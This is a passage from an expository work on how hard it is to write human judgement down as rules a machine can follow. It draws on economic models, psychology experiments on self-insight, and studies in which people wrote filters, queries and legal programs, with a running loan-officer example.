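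In the theory, judgement takes time. In each period of thinking, a person has a chance λ of working out whether the risky action is good or bad in a given situation, and each period of delay multiplies the eventual payoff by a factor δ, which is less than 1. Thinking is therefore worth a fraction λ ÷ (1 − (1 − λ)δ) of what an immediate answer would be worth. Suppose that a safe action yields 6 and a risky action is equally likely to yield 10 or 0. Someone who knew the risky action's result in advance would choose it when it yields 10 and the safe action otherwise, for an average of 8. Thinking is worthwhile if the fraction is at least 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. If each period of delay reduces the payoff by 10%, λ must be at least 23%.

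That calculation assumes the situation has already arisen. Writing a rule in advance means thinking about situations that may never arise. Suppose a lender could face 1,000 unusual kinds of applicant, each with a 1% chance of ever applying. Working out how to treat one kind takes 1 unit of effort, and the answer is worth 2 units if such a person applies. Settling all of them beforehand would take 1,000 units of effort for an expected benefit of 20. If the lender waits, it can expect about ten of them to apply, and it gets the same expected benefit for about 10 units of effort.

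Agrawal and colleagues suggest, as a speculation, that this divides decisions into three groups. People know what to do in the most common situations, because these come up so often, and can program a machine to handle them. In less common situations that a machine can still recognise, a person works out the answer at the time. The rarest situations get a safe default, which a machine can also apply. With the payoffs above, suppose that the groups make up 70%, 20% and 10% of decisions, and that delay costs the person a tenth of the value in the middle group. The average payoff is then

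0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.64

Programming the middle group as well would raise the average by 0.16 per decision, to 7.8. That gain would have to justify the work of planning for every situation in that group beforehand.

Written rules come out better in this calculation than in the main model, where the person is assumed to forget the answer after each decision. A written rule keeps the answer for the next applicant, which is a large part of the reason for writing one. Agrawal and colleagues state that most of their results also hold when experience carries over from one decision to the next.

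They compare programming a machine with drafting a contract, and quote the economist Jean Tirole's remark that a contingency can be foreseeable but not foreseen. The parties to a long supply contract could easily tie its price to the price of oil, but they may not think to. The Irish exemption for bridging loans may be another example. It was simple to write, but the Central Bank added it only in 2026, more than ten years after it introduced the limits.

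Under the theory, only people can supply judgement, because no AI could work out what outcomes are worth to a person. That assumption has become less convincing. In the Justified Posteriors interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb accepts that a machine with enough data can in principle learn to predict judgement, and admits he did not anticipate how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. He still sees limits, because there may never be enough data, people's tastes change, and much of what people want from a goal remains implicit.

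Better tools may also weaken the case for writing everything down. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, note that full automation requires someone to specify the judgement beforehand. In their model, a better tool usually makes a person's judgement more valuable. A doctor who often knows which treatment suits a diagnosis gains more from an accurate diagnostic program than one who rarely does. The more valuable the judgement, the more an organisation loses by fixing it in advance, so full automation may become less likely as tools improve.

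### A model of prediction and judgement

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 paper by Agrawal and colleagues, instead models judgement as noticing hidden attributes. In one example, a safe action always yields 6, while a risky action yields 10 if conditions are good and 0 if they are bad. Good and bad conditions are equally likely. There is a 20% chance of a hidden opportunity, which raises the risky action's yield in good conditions from 10 to 15, and a 20% chance of a hidden cost, which lowers it to 5, but never both.

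Without a prediction, the risky action has an average payoff of 5, compared with 6 for the safe action, so the decision-maker plays safe. Noticing a hidden cost changes nothing, because they were not going to take the risk. Noticing a hidden opportunity raises the risky action's average payoff to 7.5, which is 1.5 more than playing safe. The opportunity is there 20% of the time, so always spotting it is worth 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3.

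Suppose a machine predicts perfectly whether conditions are good or bad. The decision-maker takes the risk in good conditions and plays safe in bad ones, for an average of 8. A hidden opportunity no longer affects the choice, because they already take the risk whenever it could turn out better than playing safe. A hidden cost still affects it, because in good conditions it makes the risky action worth 5, which is 1 less than the safe one. Conditions are good in half of cases, and 20% of those have a hidden cost, so spotting hidden costs is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1.

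| Value of always spotting | Without prediction | With perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden opportunities | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hidden costs | 0 | 0.1 |

If the lender's safe choice is to refuse a loan, better prediction makes an officer less useful for finding reasons to approve doubtful applicants and more useful for finding reasons to refuse promising ones. This assumes the prediction is as good as the model requires. A machine that has no record of Declan's return to full pay cannot predict his repayments perfectly, so an officer who can find reasons to approve applicants like him is still valuable.

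The model also allows for limited attention. If people become worse at spotting hidden costs as they monitor more kinds of decision, they can do better by leaving some kinds entirely to the machine, even where their input would have improved the result, and concentrating on the decisions where a hidden attribute makes the most difference.

The paper derives consequences from its assumptions and measures nothing, so Nair's citation of it is not evidence that judgement is hard to codify. Its arithmetic uses only the chance of noticing a hidden attribute, not the assumption that nobody can describe judgement. A program that followed a rule anyone could read and detected hidden attributes equally often would produce the same 0.3 and 0.1.

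A judgement is hard to write down partly because of the language the rule has to use, as the counting argument proves for OR-of-ANDs form. The cost of working out cases in advance is probably another reason, although the economic models do not show how large it is. An officer who counts warning signs can write out the rule in a minute once somebody offers a scoring form. The form will not help an officer who has never thought about a self-employed builder whose orders are coming back. That officer needs time to think, and the lender has to guess whether enough such builders will apply to justify paying for that time.

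## Experiments that compare what people say with how they choose

Time to think will not help an officer who is mistaken about how they make decisions. Since the 1960s, psychologists have looked for such mistakes by having people make many decisions, working out which factors influenced them, and comparing those with the factors people say they used.

### How policy capturing works

*Policy capturing* means fitting a statistical model to one person's decisions to infer how much weight each feature carried. It grew out of a 1955 paper on clinicians by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, according to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. To test what people know about their own decisions, researchers typically go through these steps:

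1. The researcher prepares many cases that vary on the same features.
2. One person judges all of them.
3. The researcher fits a model that predicts this person's judgements from the features, which gives a fitted weight for each feature.
4. The person reports how much each feature mattered, for instance by dividing 100 points among them.
5. The researcher compares the reported weights with the fitted ones. A close match means good *self-insight*.

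The usual model is a weighted sum, which *Determinants of linear judgment* expresses as

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

where Y is the judgement, each X is a feature, each β is the weight the person gives that feature, and ε is whatever the weighted sum misses.

Suppose a loan officer rates eight invented applicants from 0 to 100. The applicants differ only in whether they have a large deposit, whether the loan is within 3.5 times their income, and whether an employer's letter confirms a higher salary.

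| Large deposit | Within income limit | Letter | Officer's rating | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 | 10 |
| No | No | Yes | 40 | 30 |
| No | Yes | No | 40 | 30 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 40 | 50 |
| Yes | No | No | 50 | 60 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 90 | 80 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90 | 80 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 90 | 100 |

The four applicants with a large deposit have an average rating of 80, and the four without one have an average of 30, so a large deposit is worth 50 points. The same calculation gives 20 points for a loan within the limit and 20 for a letter. These are about 56%, 22% and 22% of the total. If the officer reports 20% for the deposit, 30% for the income limit and 50% for the letter, the officer has poor self-insight.

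The calculation is this simple because the three features vary independently. In real files, people with large deposits often have high incomes too, so researchers may not be able to tell from a model which of the two the officer was responding to. They often invent their cases for this reason, and they need far more than eight because people do not always give the same answer to the same case.

The weighted sum in the last column is wrong by 10 points for every applicant. The officer gives credit for meeting the income limit or for having a letter, but no extra credit for both, which a weighted sum cannot represent. Its predictions still have a correlation of 0.94 with the officer's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. A model can therefore predict someone's judgements very well and still misrepresent how they reach them.

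Hammond's results are ambiguous in the same way. Ten clinicians judged the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. Models fitted to the judgements about half of the patients predicted the judgements about the other half with a median correlation of 0.85. By 1964, Hammond and colleagues had concluded that the clinicians' thinking was nearly identical to the statistical procedure. Dhami and Mumpower report that Hammond later admitted overemphasising that procedure as a model of how people combine information.

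Many people are less predictable than those clinicians. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a 1976 study in which 16 insurance agency managers judged 200 job candidates from 66 facts about each. On new cases, the correlations between the models' predictions and the managers' judgements ranged from 0.45 to 0.70.

### Stockings and a job applicant

The best-known evidence against self-insight comes from a different method, in which researchers change one thing about a situation and ask people whether it influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked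 whether it had mattered, almost everyone said no.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people may have denied being influenced to avoid looking foolish. They also admitted that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the people's reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that Nisbett and Wilson asked about the causes of a decision, which are different from the process of deciding.

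A shopper who is unaware that position affects their choice of stockings could still write a good rule for buying them, because they would not want the rule to favour the pair on the right. But the rule would not match the shopper's actual choices, and anyone who compared the two might wrongly conclude that the rule was missing something valuable.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that is closer to professional judgement. Women read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged the applicant in four ways and reported how each factor had influenced them. Observers who had not seen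 the application guessed how such factors would affect their own judgements.

| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were very accurate about what had influenced their view of the applicant's intelligence, but almost completely wrong about what had influenced their other judgements. In both cases, their reports resembled the guesses of people who had never seen the application. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by looking for a plausible cause, not by observing how they reached it, and that they are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

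However, the experiment compares group averages across only five factors, so one badly misjudged factor could greatly reduce a correlation. Each woman also read only one application, so nobody could work out what had influenced her in particular. Policy capturing avoids this problem because the same person judges many cases.

### What professionals report

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein of studies that compared people's reported weights with their fitted weights. Most of the people studied were clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. The review found serious discrepancies in every study that allowed the comparison, but Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that almost all the studies found some match. They suggested that these professionals were recalling rules from their training, and could have reported the same weights before judging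 any cases. If so, this helps anyone who wants to write rules, because whatever a profession teaches explicitly is already in words.

In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) asked two brokers to rate 128 invented companies on a nine-point scale, from a strong recommendation not to buy the stock to a strong recommendation to buy it. Each company was described by 11 features with two possible values, such as rising or falling earnings. One of the brokers had chosen the features as the fewest he could comfortably work with. The two thought they had similar approaches, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.32.

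Each broker then divided 100 points among the features. Slovic first measured importance by how far the average rating moved when a feature changed, alone or in combination with others. By this measure, the broker who had selected the features described his weights extremely well, and his colleague did less well. Neither broker's report came close to Slovic's other measure, each feature's share of the variation in the ratings. This measure squares the effects, which exaggerates the gap between strong and weak features. In the loan example, it would turn shares of 56%, 22% and 22% into 76%, 12% and 12%. Slovic preferred the first measure if one expects experts to have some insight into their own weights, but the comparison was partly meant to test whether they do.

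The brokers also interpreted some features in light of others. For the broker who had selected the features, five of the 11 had no reliable effect alone, but four of those five mattered in combination with other features. For instance, a high dividend raised his rating of a company when its profit margins were falling and lowered it when they were rising. A model that only added up separately weighted features would have captured almost none of these combined effects.

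When Slovic showed him a graph of the pattern, the broker explained that a growing company usually keeps its money to invest, so a high dividend is a bad sign, but in a struggling company a high dividend makes up for poor earnings. Nisbett and Wilson might reply that he was inventing a plausible reason on the spot. Even so, he had given the analyst a condition to write down and test, which he might not have mentioned without the graph.

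Two brokers are too few to support conclusions about brokers in general. In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman likewise asked readers to treat their later experiment as an illustration of the method.

Doherty and colleagues report a larger comparison from a study of salaries at Bowling Green State University. Faculty members assigned salaries to 175 profiles of colleagues, and 40 of them also reported their weights. For all 40, the fitted weights predicted their other salary decisions better than the reported weights did. The reported weights might still have been quite good, since their predictions could have been only slightly worse in each case.

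In another study they describe, six negotiators from the two sides of a bitter strike at Dow Chemical in 1971 took part in a re-enactment and rated 25 possible contracts. The weights they reported did not closely match the weights fitted to their ratings. After years of negotiating with their opponents, they were also wrongly confident that they understood the other side's priorities.

### Recognising a policy

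People may know more about their policies than they can report as numbers. In 1989, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty asked 40 graduating accounting students to rate 160 invented job offers, each with 19 features, and fitted a policy to each student's ratings. Eleven students agreed to return. The researchers showed them a table of all 40 policies, each consisting of 19 numbers, and asked them to find their own. Seven succeeded. If all 11 had been guessing, the probability of at least seven being right would have been about two in a billion. According to Doherty and colleagues, *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) replicated and extended the result.

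Doherty and colleagues compare this to the way people know their own faces. Someone may be unable to describe their face well but can easily pick it out from a set of pictures. Polanyi had made a similar point about the faces of friends.

Picking out a policy takes much less information than producing one. Even if the students only had to mark each of the 19 features as high, medium or low, they would have more than a billion possible answers, whereas the table had only 40 rows. One or two distinctive numbers might also be enough to identify a row. A student who knew only that they had cared most about commute length could look for a large number in that column and ignore the rest.

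An officer who can recognise their policy but not write it out has some knowledge of it and struggles to put it into words. A lender could help by fitting several candidate policies and asking the officer to choose one, but this only works if a good policy is among them. How many people could recognise their own policy is unclear, because four of the 11 students tested chose the wrong row and the other 29 of the original 40 never took the test.

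### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that earlier studies probably mischaracterised people's self-insight by assuming that everyone uses a full weighted sum. People often take short cuts, and someone who describes theirs correctly may still appear to be wrong.

Their five studies included 1,144 American adults, of whom 723 made choices and 421 were observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table listed nine features of each option, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and the amount of traffic nearby. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not warn them that they would have to report it. In the film study, people had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, so their choices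 had a small consequence.

Afterwards, people reported how much they had cared about each feature. They also read descriptions of three short cuts and rated how well each one fitted what they had done:

- deciding on a single feature
- giving equal weight to every feature they considered
- noting only which option was better on a feature, and ignoring by how much

These combine into six methods, including the full weighted sum with no short cuts. Fitting all six to each person's choices showed that only 40% of people had used the full weighted sum.

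| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people in the home studies, and 15% in the film study, based their choices on a single feature. They could get a perfect correlation just by naming that feature, but excluding them lowers the averages only slightly. People also didn't score well merely because they knew which features they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues considered only each person's three most important features, the average correlations were still 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, though only 0.42 for films.

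Nisbett and Wilson had called for a test of whether people know more about their own judgements than an outsider could work out, and the observers provided it. Each observer saw all 100 of one person's choices and then reported that person's weights and method. Only the observers earned more money for more accurate answers. Their weights were still less accurate than those reported by the people who had made the choices, with an average correlation 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The people who had made the choices were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to identify the correct method.

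This advantage could come from observing one's own thinking, or from what one already knew about oneself, such as a dislike of small homes. Morris and colleagues think the first explanation is more likely, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they do not claim to have settled the question. The source of an officer's knowledge should matter little to a lender who wants an accurate rule.

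Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results of the home studies. The scientists underestimated how accurately people report their weights. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average prediction of 0.32. But the scientists expected 36% of people to report correctly how they combine the weights, which was almost exactly right.

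Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the researchers' tests or questionnaires, including scales on which people rated their own insight, reliably predicted it. A lender therefore probably cannot find the officers who know their own weights by asking them.

### Food choices and professional decisions

In *What You Bring to the Table*, a student thesis from Claremont McKenna College, Farber (2026) reported a much less favourable result. Farber asked 471 undergraduates and paid adults to make 27 choices between two foods that differed on nine features, and to rank the features by importance. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the feature that had mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. For 53.8% of the participants, Farber could not identify any systematic strategy.

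Farber concludes that food choice is more complex than other kinds of decision. If people have no stable way of choosing food, they have no policy to report, and their rankings could not have been accurate. But 27 choices are very few for estimating the importance of nine features. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that measuring one person's weights accurately required a large number. Some of Farber's participants may have been right about which feature mattered most to them, and the study's estimate wrong. The thesis gives reason to doubt that the results for homes apply to every kind of choice, but it is weaker evidence about self-insight than the larger experiments.

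Choosing a home or a film also differs from professional judgement because the correct answer is usually just what the person prefers. A loan officer is trying to predict repayment and may be following a policy that somebody else wrote. Training could make the officer's explanation of their decisions more accurate, as Nisbett and Wilson suggested, or the officer might recite the official policy while deciding in some other way.

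The tables in these experiments also listed every feature, so participants did not have to pick them out themselves. An officer reading a file has to notice what is relevant before weighing it, and interviewers have found that experts leave out steps when they describe their work. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of a feature's influence when nobody has listed it.

Officers may also have reasons to misreport what they know. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* describes five experiments in which 2,191 people reported how much they wanted various outcomes. Their reports generally matched their choices, and matched them better than observers' guesses did. But people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to distort how much they cared about others. An officer who is harder on applicants from certain neighbourhoods might likewise misreport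 this, so a lender looking for that kind of influence should rely more on the officer's decisions than on the interview.

### Why weights are not enough for a rule

Someone who reports their weights accurately has still not given a complete rule, because the same weights can lead to different choices depending on how they are combined. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 5, and the kitchen and quietness a weight of 3 each. One home scores 9 out of 10 for size and 4 for each of the others. A second home scores 3 for size and 5 for each of the others. If the renter multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, the first home wins by 69 to 45. If the renter only notes which home is better on each feature and adds up the weights of the features each home wins, the second home wins by 6 to 5.

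The same thing can happen with the eight loan applicants. Imagine a second officer whose ratings are exactly those in the weighted-sum column. The two officers have identical fitted weights, and both could report them perfectly. If the lender approves everyone with a rating of at least 85, the first officer's rule is

approve if (large deposit AND within income limit) OR (large deposit AND letter)

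and the second officer's rule is

approve if large deposit AND within income limit AND letter

Declan has a large deposit and is over the income limit. If he also has a letter from his employer, the first officer approves his loan and the second rejects it.

This is why the figures of 35%, 36% and 47% matter more for rule writing than the high correlations for weights. They are well above the 17% that guessing would produce, but in all three studies more than half of the people misreported how they had combined the features. They only had to judge whether descriptions of the short cuts applied to them, and putting a method into their own words is presumably harder.

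The percentages make people look somewhat worse than they were. Someone had to be right about all three short cuts to get the whole method right, and a person with a 70% chance of being right about each one, independently, would do so only about a third of the time. The fitted method can also be wrong. When Morris and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated decision-makers, it failed to identify the correct short cuts for up to a fifth of them. These errors are too few to explain most of the mismatches, but real people may also choose in ways that none of the six methods describes.

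None of the six methods can describe an exception. The models assume that each feature counts in the same way whatever the others are, so they cannot represent "unless the income is about to recover", or a dividend that is good news in one company and bad news in another. Morris and colleagues report checks suggesting that this assumption was roughly right for homes and films. It was wrong for Slovic's brokers, and it would also be wrong for an officer who makes exceptions.

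An interviewer could tell the two loan officers apart by asking whether a letter helps an applicant whose loan is already within the income limit. The first officer would say no, and the second would say yes. Neither is likely to mention this when asked how much letters matter, but an analyst could work out what to ask by looking at the cases where the weighted sum mispredicts the first officer's ratings.

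## Experiments in which people write rules for a machine

In the experiments with brokers and home-seekers, researchers inferred each person's rule from their choices. Other researchers have asked people to write the rule themselves, then checked whether a machine following it makes the decisions they would make. Writing a rule is harder than reporting weights, because people must also express what they know in a form the machine accepts.

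### Three ways to build a comment filter

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for online comments. Most were undergraduates at two American universities. Participants imagined that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral, and decided for themselves which comments to remove. The comments came from real videos on a political news channel.

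Each person first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove". The researchers judged each filter against its author's own marks. Tastes varied, and for half of the comments, no more than 75% of the people who judged them agreed with the majority.

Participants then built a filter in each of three ways, in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

- **Labelling examples.** The person marked more comments, and a program learned from the marks. It kept offering the comments it was least certain about.
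- **Writing rules.** The person listed words and phrases, and the filter removed comments that contained them in the combinations the person chose.
- **Instructing a language model.** The person described the unwanted comments in ordinary English, and could add examples.

A rule could require a phrase from each of two lists and exempt comments containing a phrase from a third. For example, a rule might remove comments that contain both an insult and a political word, unless they mention gun rights. The filter removed any comment that matched at least one rule, so the rules together had an OR-of-ANDs form. The software also suggested similar phrases and caught variant spellings.

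Wang and colleagues used four measures. *Accuracy* is the share of all comments that the filter handled correctly. The others are

precision = unwanted comments removed ÷ all comments removed

recall = unwanted comments removed ÷ all unwanted comments

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. On average, participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 comments. Suppose one filter removes 20 comments, of which 10 are unwanted, and another removes 40, of which 20 are unwanted. Both have a precision of 0.5, but the second has twice the recall, so its F1 is 0.53 compared with 0.36 for the first. Both filters are 65% accurate, but so is a filter that removes nothing, so F1 is the more useful measure here.

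The table gives the average differences after 15 minutes. An asterisk marks those that are statistically significant.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions minus rules | 0.001 | −0.023 | 0.232* | 0.105* |
| Instructions minus labels | −0.003 | 0.074 | 0.205* | 0.141* |
| Rules minus labels | −0.004 | 0.097* | −0.027 | 0.036 |

Instructions had the best F1, mainly because of their higher recall. Their recall was 0.232 higher than that of rules, so with 35 unwanted comments per person, they removed about eight more of them. But accuracy was almost identical, so the instructions must also have removed about eight more comments that the person wanted to keep.

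Whether this is an improvement depends on the person. One participant feared ending up in an echo chamber and preferred to remove too little. Another thought losing a harmless post hardly mattered, because there would always be more posts to read.

The language model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores do not measure what people could achieve with a current one.

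The lead over rules also shrank, from 0.155 in F1 after five minutes to 0.133 after ten and 0.105 at the end. People who wrote instructions reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average, and made fewer changes as time went on. People who wrote rules kept adding words and catching more unwanted comments. The experiment ended too soon to show whether they would have caught up.

Precision stopped improving whether participants wrote rules or instructions. To improve a filter, they usually added a new category of unwanted comment, because making an existing category more exact took more thought. In OR-of-ANDs form, they were adding conjunctions when they needed to add conditions to existing ones. A lender who asks an officer for rules might likewise get a growing list of reasons to reject people and few of the exceptions that would help someone like Declan.

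### Vague preferences and clear ones

Wang and colleagues asked participants which method they would use in real life, and there was no clear favourite. The participants' written answers, and interviews with 13 of them, suggest that the easiest method depended on what a person already knew about their own preferences.

Labelling was easiest for people who reacted strongly to particular comments but could not say what the bad ones had in common. One of them trusted the program more than themselves to find the pattern. Participants also rated labelling as less demanding and less frustrating than the other methods. But it annoyed people who already knew what they wanted. One had decided to remove calls for violence but could not find any to label. Another worried that if the unwanted comments all happened to mention Texas, the program would remove everything about Texas.

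Rules suited people who wanted to avoid a specific topic. One participant said that after a bombing that affected them personally, they would list a few relevant words. Rules worked less well for general themes. A participant who could easily list swear words did not know which words would identify violence. People found it easiest to instruct the language model when their preferences were clear and general. One said that a rule might need 1,000 words, but ten of them would be enough to give the model the idea.

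Another participant wanted to remove personal attacks against organisations, and used AND to join a list of attacking phrases to a list of organisations. The rule failed in the same way as the analyst's rule for news reports, because it did not test who was being attacked. The participant had already stated their preference in clear English, but could not express it as a combination of word lists.

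The students in Chen and colleagues' study often wanted help with thresholds because they did not know which number to write.

Instructions also caused difficulties. Participants struggled to explain the difference between a threat and a harmless use of "shoot" or "kill", or between a mild insult and a serious one. The model removed the comment "Jessica is the best" for no reason its user could see, and sometimes kept a comment that a user had pasted into the instruction as an example of what to remove. A better model might well avoid such mistakes. However, one participant wanted to remove irrelevant comments, and the model had no access to the video they were about, which any model would need to judge relevance.

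To make their instructions more precise, several participants added lists of forbidden words, which turned the instructions back into something like rules. Others added examples, and four people added more than five. Some still preferred real rules for a reason unrelated to performance. One said prompts were better at catching things, but with rules they knew what was going into the filter.

### AND, OR and NOT

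Participants in the filter experiment built their rules from "include" and "exclude" conditions on a form. Many databases and programming languages instead require people to write AND, OR and NOT, and untrained people do not use these words the way a computer does. *Tabular and Textual Methods for Selecting Objects from a Group*, a study of how people express and interpret queries, identifies three sources of confusion.

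First, people read AND in two ways, depending on the context. Suppose a lender has 100 files, of which 60 show a large deposit, 30 contain an employer's letter and 20 have both. A manager who asks a colleague for "the files with a large deposit and the files with a letter" expects the 70 files that have at least one of the two, but the computer query "large deposit AND letter" returns only the 20 that have both.

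People also vary in how much of a query they think NOT covers, and their reading depends on whether AND or OR comes next. The query "NOT large deposit AND letter" selects the ten files that have a letter but no large deposit if NOT applies only to the deposit, and 80 files if NOT applies to the whole phrase.

Finally, people often ignore parentheses. Consider the rule

approve if (large deposit OR within income limit) AND letter

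Declan has a large deposit, but this rule rejects him if he has not yet got his letter. Someone who overlooks the parentheses might read the rule as "large deposit, OR within income limit AND letter", which would approve him.

In all three cases, the person writing the rule may know exactly what they want and still write something else. The computer gives no warning, because the mistaken rule is still valid. If a lender then compares the rule with the officer's decisions, the mismatch could look like poor self-insight.

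The proposed remedy is a table that people fill in without naming the operators. Pane and Myers (2006) point out that most earlier research studied people using existing programming languages, so it gives little information about how people would express the same ideas without those languages' restrictions.

A form can prevent mistakes with connectives, but it does not give the rule-writer any new conditions to combine. The participant who wanted to remove attacks on organisations, for example, was already using a form.

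### One speed limit and 52 programs

In 2013 the computer scientists Lisa Shay and Greg Conti, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and their colleague John Nelson tested whether these problems remain when a written law already sets the conditions. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* describes their experiment, which used one of the simplest laws they could find. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), they gave 52 programmers the same driving data and asked each to write a program that would issue speeding tickets.

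Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task. They worked separately, using speeds from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and speed limits from a second dataset. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every reading above the limit.

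For example, suppose the speed limit is 55 miles per hour and a car's computer records these eight speeds in order: 54, 56, 57, 56, 54, 53, 56, 54.

| How the program treats speeding | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit is an offence | 4 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit is an offence | 2 |
| A driver can commit only one offence per journey | 1 |
| Speeds up to 5 miles per hour over the limit are acceptable | 0 |

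All four programs treat 56 as more than 55. They differ in what they count as one offence and how much speeding they allow, and the number on a speed limit sign doesn't settle either question. A mortgage lender usually avoids the first problem because each application is a separate case. But if a rejected couple reapply the next morning for a slightly smaller loan, the lender also has to decide whether it has one case or two.

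Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave groups of programmers different instructions. A group told to follow the "letter of the law" issued 498 speeding tickets for a 66-minute drive, while a group told to follow the "intent of the law" issued one. The driver had rarely exceeded the speed limit, and never by more than 10 miles per hour.

The contrast between 498 and one exaggerates how much people disagree about the same rule, because the two groups had different goals. Programming mistakes may also have contributed to the range. But the law's wording did not specify whether to count readings or stretches of driving, so even programmers who wanted to follow it exactly had to choose.

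The experiment rules out several explanations for disagreement that are hard to separate when an officer writes their own rule. The programmers had the same data, so none of them knew more about the drive than the others. They were not describing their own past decisions, so poor self-insight could not have misled them. They also did not have to put the law into words, because legislators had already done so. The law was incomplete as instructions for a machine, and each programmer filled the gaps differently.

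Police officers had been filling these gaps without writing anything down. An officer with a speed gun sees only a few moments of a journey. According to Ars Technica, most officers allow drivers 5 to 10 miles per hour above the limit. Even a careful driver may need some allowance. During the recorded drive, hills pushed the car over the limit although its cruise control was set correctly, according to Practical Ethics. In a later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that legislators wrote some laws assuming, without saying so, that enforcement would be lenient and leave room for discretion.

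Some of this leniency is easy to put into a program. Hartzog and colleagues mention that cameras at traffic lights often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light turns red. But somebody has to choose such numbers, and in the experiment students with no legal training did. Robohub reports that the researchers wanted people with real authority over the rules to make these decisions. One precaution they suggested was a detailed written specification, like the one they gave some of the programmers after a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked it.

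When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The other said she would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. Some may have disliked constant surveillance more than the rule they had written. Still, a programmer can follow a law faithfully and produce decisions they would not accept for themselves.

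Adding a legal expert does not reliably solve the problem. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into a program that would tell members of the public how the law applied to them. Nine teams contained only computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The teams worked from text chosen by the researchers, which contained both clear and open-ended provisions.

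Even when a team included a legal expert, its program usually gave incorrect advice and made the law appear stricter than it was. The participants did not notice. Escher and colleagues attribute much of this to differences in how computer scientists and lawyers reason. Computer scientists learn to work within a fixed set of rules, while lawyers learn to consider a law's purpose and consequences, and the teams had no good way to combine these approaches.

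These were students working on a short project, and a government department could test its software more thoroughly. But Escher and colleagues describe similar errors in practice. Colorado's benefits system asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that was not in the law or the official guidance. An officer who gives a lender a good written rule should therefore also check how the programmer has turned it into code, preferably by looking at the software's decisions on real files.

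### Criteria that change during grading

Looking at real decisions can also change a rule writer's mind. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this when nine software developers wrote criteria for judging a language model's output. All nine had built products with such models.

The model had read 100 tweets and picked out up to three well-known people, organisations or other things from each. The developers had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of automatic checks that would identify its bad answers. They worked with a program called EvalGen, which went through these steps:

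1. The program suggested criteria, which the developer could change, delete or add to.
2. It wrote several versions of a check for each criterion, either as computer code or as an instruction to a language model.
3. Meanwhile, the developer graded some of the answers as good or bad.
4. The program selected the version of each check that best matched those grades.

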